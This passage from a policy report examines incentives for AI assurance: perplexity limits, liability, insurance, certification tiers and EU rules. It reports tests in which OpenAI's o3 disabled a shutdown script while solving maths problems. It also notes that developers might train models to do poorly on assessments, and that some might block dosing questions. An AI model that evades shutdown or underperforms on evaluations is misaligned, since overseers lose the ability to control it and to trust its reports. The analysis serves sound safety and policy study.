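Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or word fragment) that came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a rule could require new safeguards for any model whose perplexity falls below a set floor.

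Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

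Developers first train a language model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much better at writing software or operating a computer without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity floor could no longer spend more on text prediction, but could spend as much as it liked on reinforcement learning. Boeing's managers responded similarly to a threshold when they avoided features that might have required simulator training.

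More reinforcement learning could also make models harder to assure. Catalini and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. Telling it to allow the shutdown reduced this to seven. The researchers who ran the tests mainly blamed reinforcement learning, because it can reward a model for removing obstacles to finishing a task. They didn't compare versions of o3 with more and less of this training, so the tests don't show how much a perplexity limit would matter.

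Kaplan's argument is the most direct claim so far that a safety rule would influence how general AI is designed. But it is a prediction about a limit that nobody has adopted, and it comes from a company that competes with OpenAI. A limit based on performance in realistic tasks would make this route less attractive, but the tests would cost more, and developers might train models to do poorly on them.

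### Pressure toward more control

Some companies are moving the other way. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if it could finish only by working around the rules.

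Both requirements should make assurance easier, because a test for whether a model stops on command is much simpler to write than one for whether it handles correspondence well. The requirements may also cost Microsoft some sales, since a model that gives up when it meets a restriction will finish fewer tasks. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so its models' behaviour after that will be better evidence than the draft.

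Buyers can also demand assurance. American hospitals and other health care providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that the providers argue developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The providers would also save money and avoid blame, so their request isn't evidence that they would pay more for a safer product.

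Even buyers who would pay more for a well-assured product may be unable to tell which products are well assured. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good used cars from bad ones. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a well-assured agent and $60 for a poorly assured one, and assurance costs the developer $20. If the buyer can't tell them apart and half are well assured, the buyer pays $80 for either. A developer who pays for assurance keeps $60 and one who doesn't keeps $80, so developers stop paying for it.

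A reliable certificate costing $5 would change that. The careful developer could charge $100 and keep $75, while the careless one could charge only $60.

Investors have a similar difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small, and their paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification. The survey can't show what these investors do when a careful company grows more slowly than a careless one.

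### Making companies pay for harm

Liability can increase what a company is willing to spend on verification. Suppose an agent does a task for $80 less than a person would charge. In one task in 100,000, the agent makes an error that causes $20 million of harm, an average of $200 per task. For simplicity, assume the person never makes such an error. A check costs $50 per task and catches nine in ten of these errors, which reduces the average harm to $20 per task.

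| Share of the harm the company pays for | Company's gain per task without checks | Company's gain per task with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $50 | $27 |
| 30% | $20 | $24 |
| 100% | −$120 | $10 |

With these numbers, the company does better by checking once it pays for more than about 28% of the harm. At 15%, it makes the most money by skipping the checks, even though the total harm far exceeds the saving.

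The threat of being sued may not make the checks worthwhile for a company. If it has only $3 million, it can pay no more than 15% of a $20 million claim. Rogers's finding that device safety improved more at large companies fits this. Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. If they succeed in only a quarter of cases, even a wealthy company pays for only 25% of the harm on average and still gains by skipping the checks.

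Responsibility for harm is likely to be harder to prove with a general agent. The model's developer can blame the product's builder, the builder can blame the user's instructions, and each may hold part of the evidence. Making the developer liable puts pressure on the party that can change the model. But if a hospital using the model pays nothing, its staff, who may be the only people who know the patient, have less reason to catch errors.

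### Insurance with and without inspection

Insurance can help a small company pay large claims, but it can also weaken the incentive to be careful. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses this for professional firms, such as radiology practices, that use AI and rely on their staff to catch its mistakes. Clients can't see how good the staff are, but a firm can show confidence in them by promising to pay damages when they miss an error, because that promise costs a careful firm less than a careless one.

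Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 10% of jobs. Careful staff catch 80% of the mistakes and careless staff catch 20%, so errors reach clients in 2% of jobs at careful firms and 8% at careless ones. Each firm promises to pay clients $10,000 for every error that reaches them, and clients can always prove the error. Half of all firms are careful, and the insurer adds nothing to its premiums for its own costs.

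| Insurance | Cost per job, careful firm | Cost per job, careless firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $800 | $600 |
| Covers everything, no inspection | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Covers 60%, no inspection | $380 | $620 | $240 |
| Covers everything, inspection identifies the firm's type half the time | $350 | $650 | $300 |

An insurer that covers everything and never inspects has to charge both firms the same premium. The careless firm can then make the same promise at the same price, and the promise no longer tells clients anything. Bauer proves this in general. The difference in cost between the two firms is

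t × D × Δρ × [r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q]

where t is the chance that the AI fails and someone could prove it, D is the payment promised, and Δρ is the gap between the two firms' chances of catching an error. The bracket contains r, the share of damages the firm pays itself, λ, the insurer's markup, and q, the chance that an inspection reveals the firm's type. If r and q are both zero, the bracket is zero, and so is the difference.

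A larger policy doesn't solve this. In Bauer's model, when the insurer never inspects, only the firm's own capital determines the range of jobs over which one certificate can separate careful firms from careless ones. Insurers began selling dedicated AI liability cover in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions, while some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. On this analysis, the new cover improves assurance only to the extent that insurers inspect how their customers work.

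The result is theoretical, its example values aren't estimates, and its author works for a compliance firm. Applying it to developers of general AI is an extrapolation, but the logic is similar. A developer has no financial reason to make its agent safer if it pays nothing when the agent causes harm and pays the same premium regardless of how careful it is. To charge careful developers less, an insurer would need the kind of access that embedded assessors now have. Inspecting a general agent would also cost more than inspecting one fixed service, so insurers might cover only specified uses, which would reward developers for narrowing what their agents do.

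### Certificates that bring access

Certification can also reward a developer with access to customers. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider agents that operate a person's existing accounts, for example to compare products or book a trip. Developers hesitate to invest in working with a platform that can block any agent. But if users can send in any agent they like, the developer may spend too little on preventing harm to the platform and other people.

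They propose a compromise in which a platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but can still refuse an uncertified one. To be certified, an agent must act only with the user's permission, let the user withdraw it, keep auditable records, and limit how much data it takes and how heavily it loads the site. In their simulations this works better than giving either side full control, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from a real dispute.

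A certificate could come in tiers that match what an agent is allowed to do. The failure rates below are invented, and the cost of $5 per trial is close to the *Video2World* average.

| What the certificate allows | Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials | Cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an account and summarising it | 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 |
| Preparing payments for the user to approve | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 |
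| Making payments alone | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 |

A developer that can't support the strongest claim could still sell an agent with a narrower range of actions, and would know what evidence to produce before adding more actions. If the only certificate were at the strictest level, the developer might stay uncertified and look for platforms that don't require one.

Tiers also give developers a reason to stay just below a boundary. A company might add an approval button so that its agent qualifies for the middle tier, knowing that most users will press it without reading what they are approving. The certifier would then have to measure how often users catch errors, as a car maker would have to measure how often drivers do.

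### Duties that follow actual use

A law can also base duties on how people use a product, whatever its maker claims. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT under its Digital Services Act because it had more than 45 million monthly users. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), OpenAI has four months to comply with rules that require it to assess and reduce risks, including risks to users' well-being. A disclaimer can't exempt the company, because the designation depends on the number of users.

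*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function but not its conversation. Medical advice that ChatGPT gives without searching may therefore fall outside it. Counting all users also doesn't show how many of them rely on the product for something dangerous.

A rule could instead count the people who use a system for a sensitive purpose. Suppose a drug-dosing app has 50,000 users, and a general chatbot has 100 million, of whom 2% ask it about doses. The chatbot advises two million people on doses, 40 times as many as the app. If duties depend on the use a developer claims for its product, only the app's maker has to produce evidence. If they start once 100,000 people ask a system about doses, that duty falls only on the chatbot's developer, which can spread the cost over far more users.

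To apply such a rule, someone has to sort conversations by subject, which raises privacy problems and gives developers a reason not to look closely. The evidence would also arrive only after many people had used the product. Some developers would probably respond by blocking questions about doses. That would protect users from wrong answers, but some of them would have no doctor or pharmacist to ask instead.
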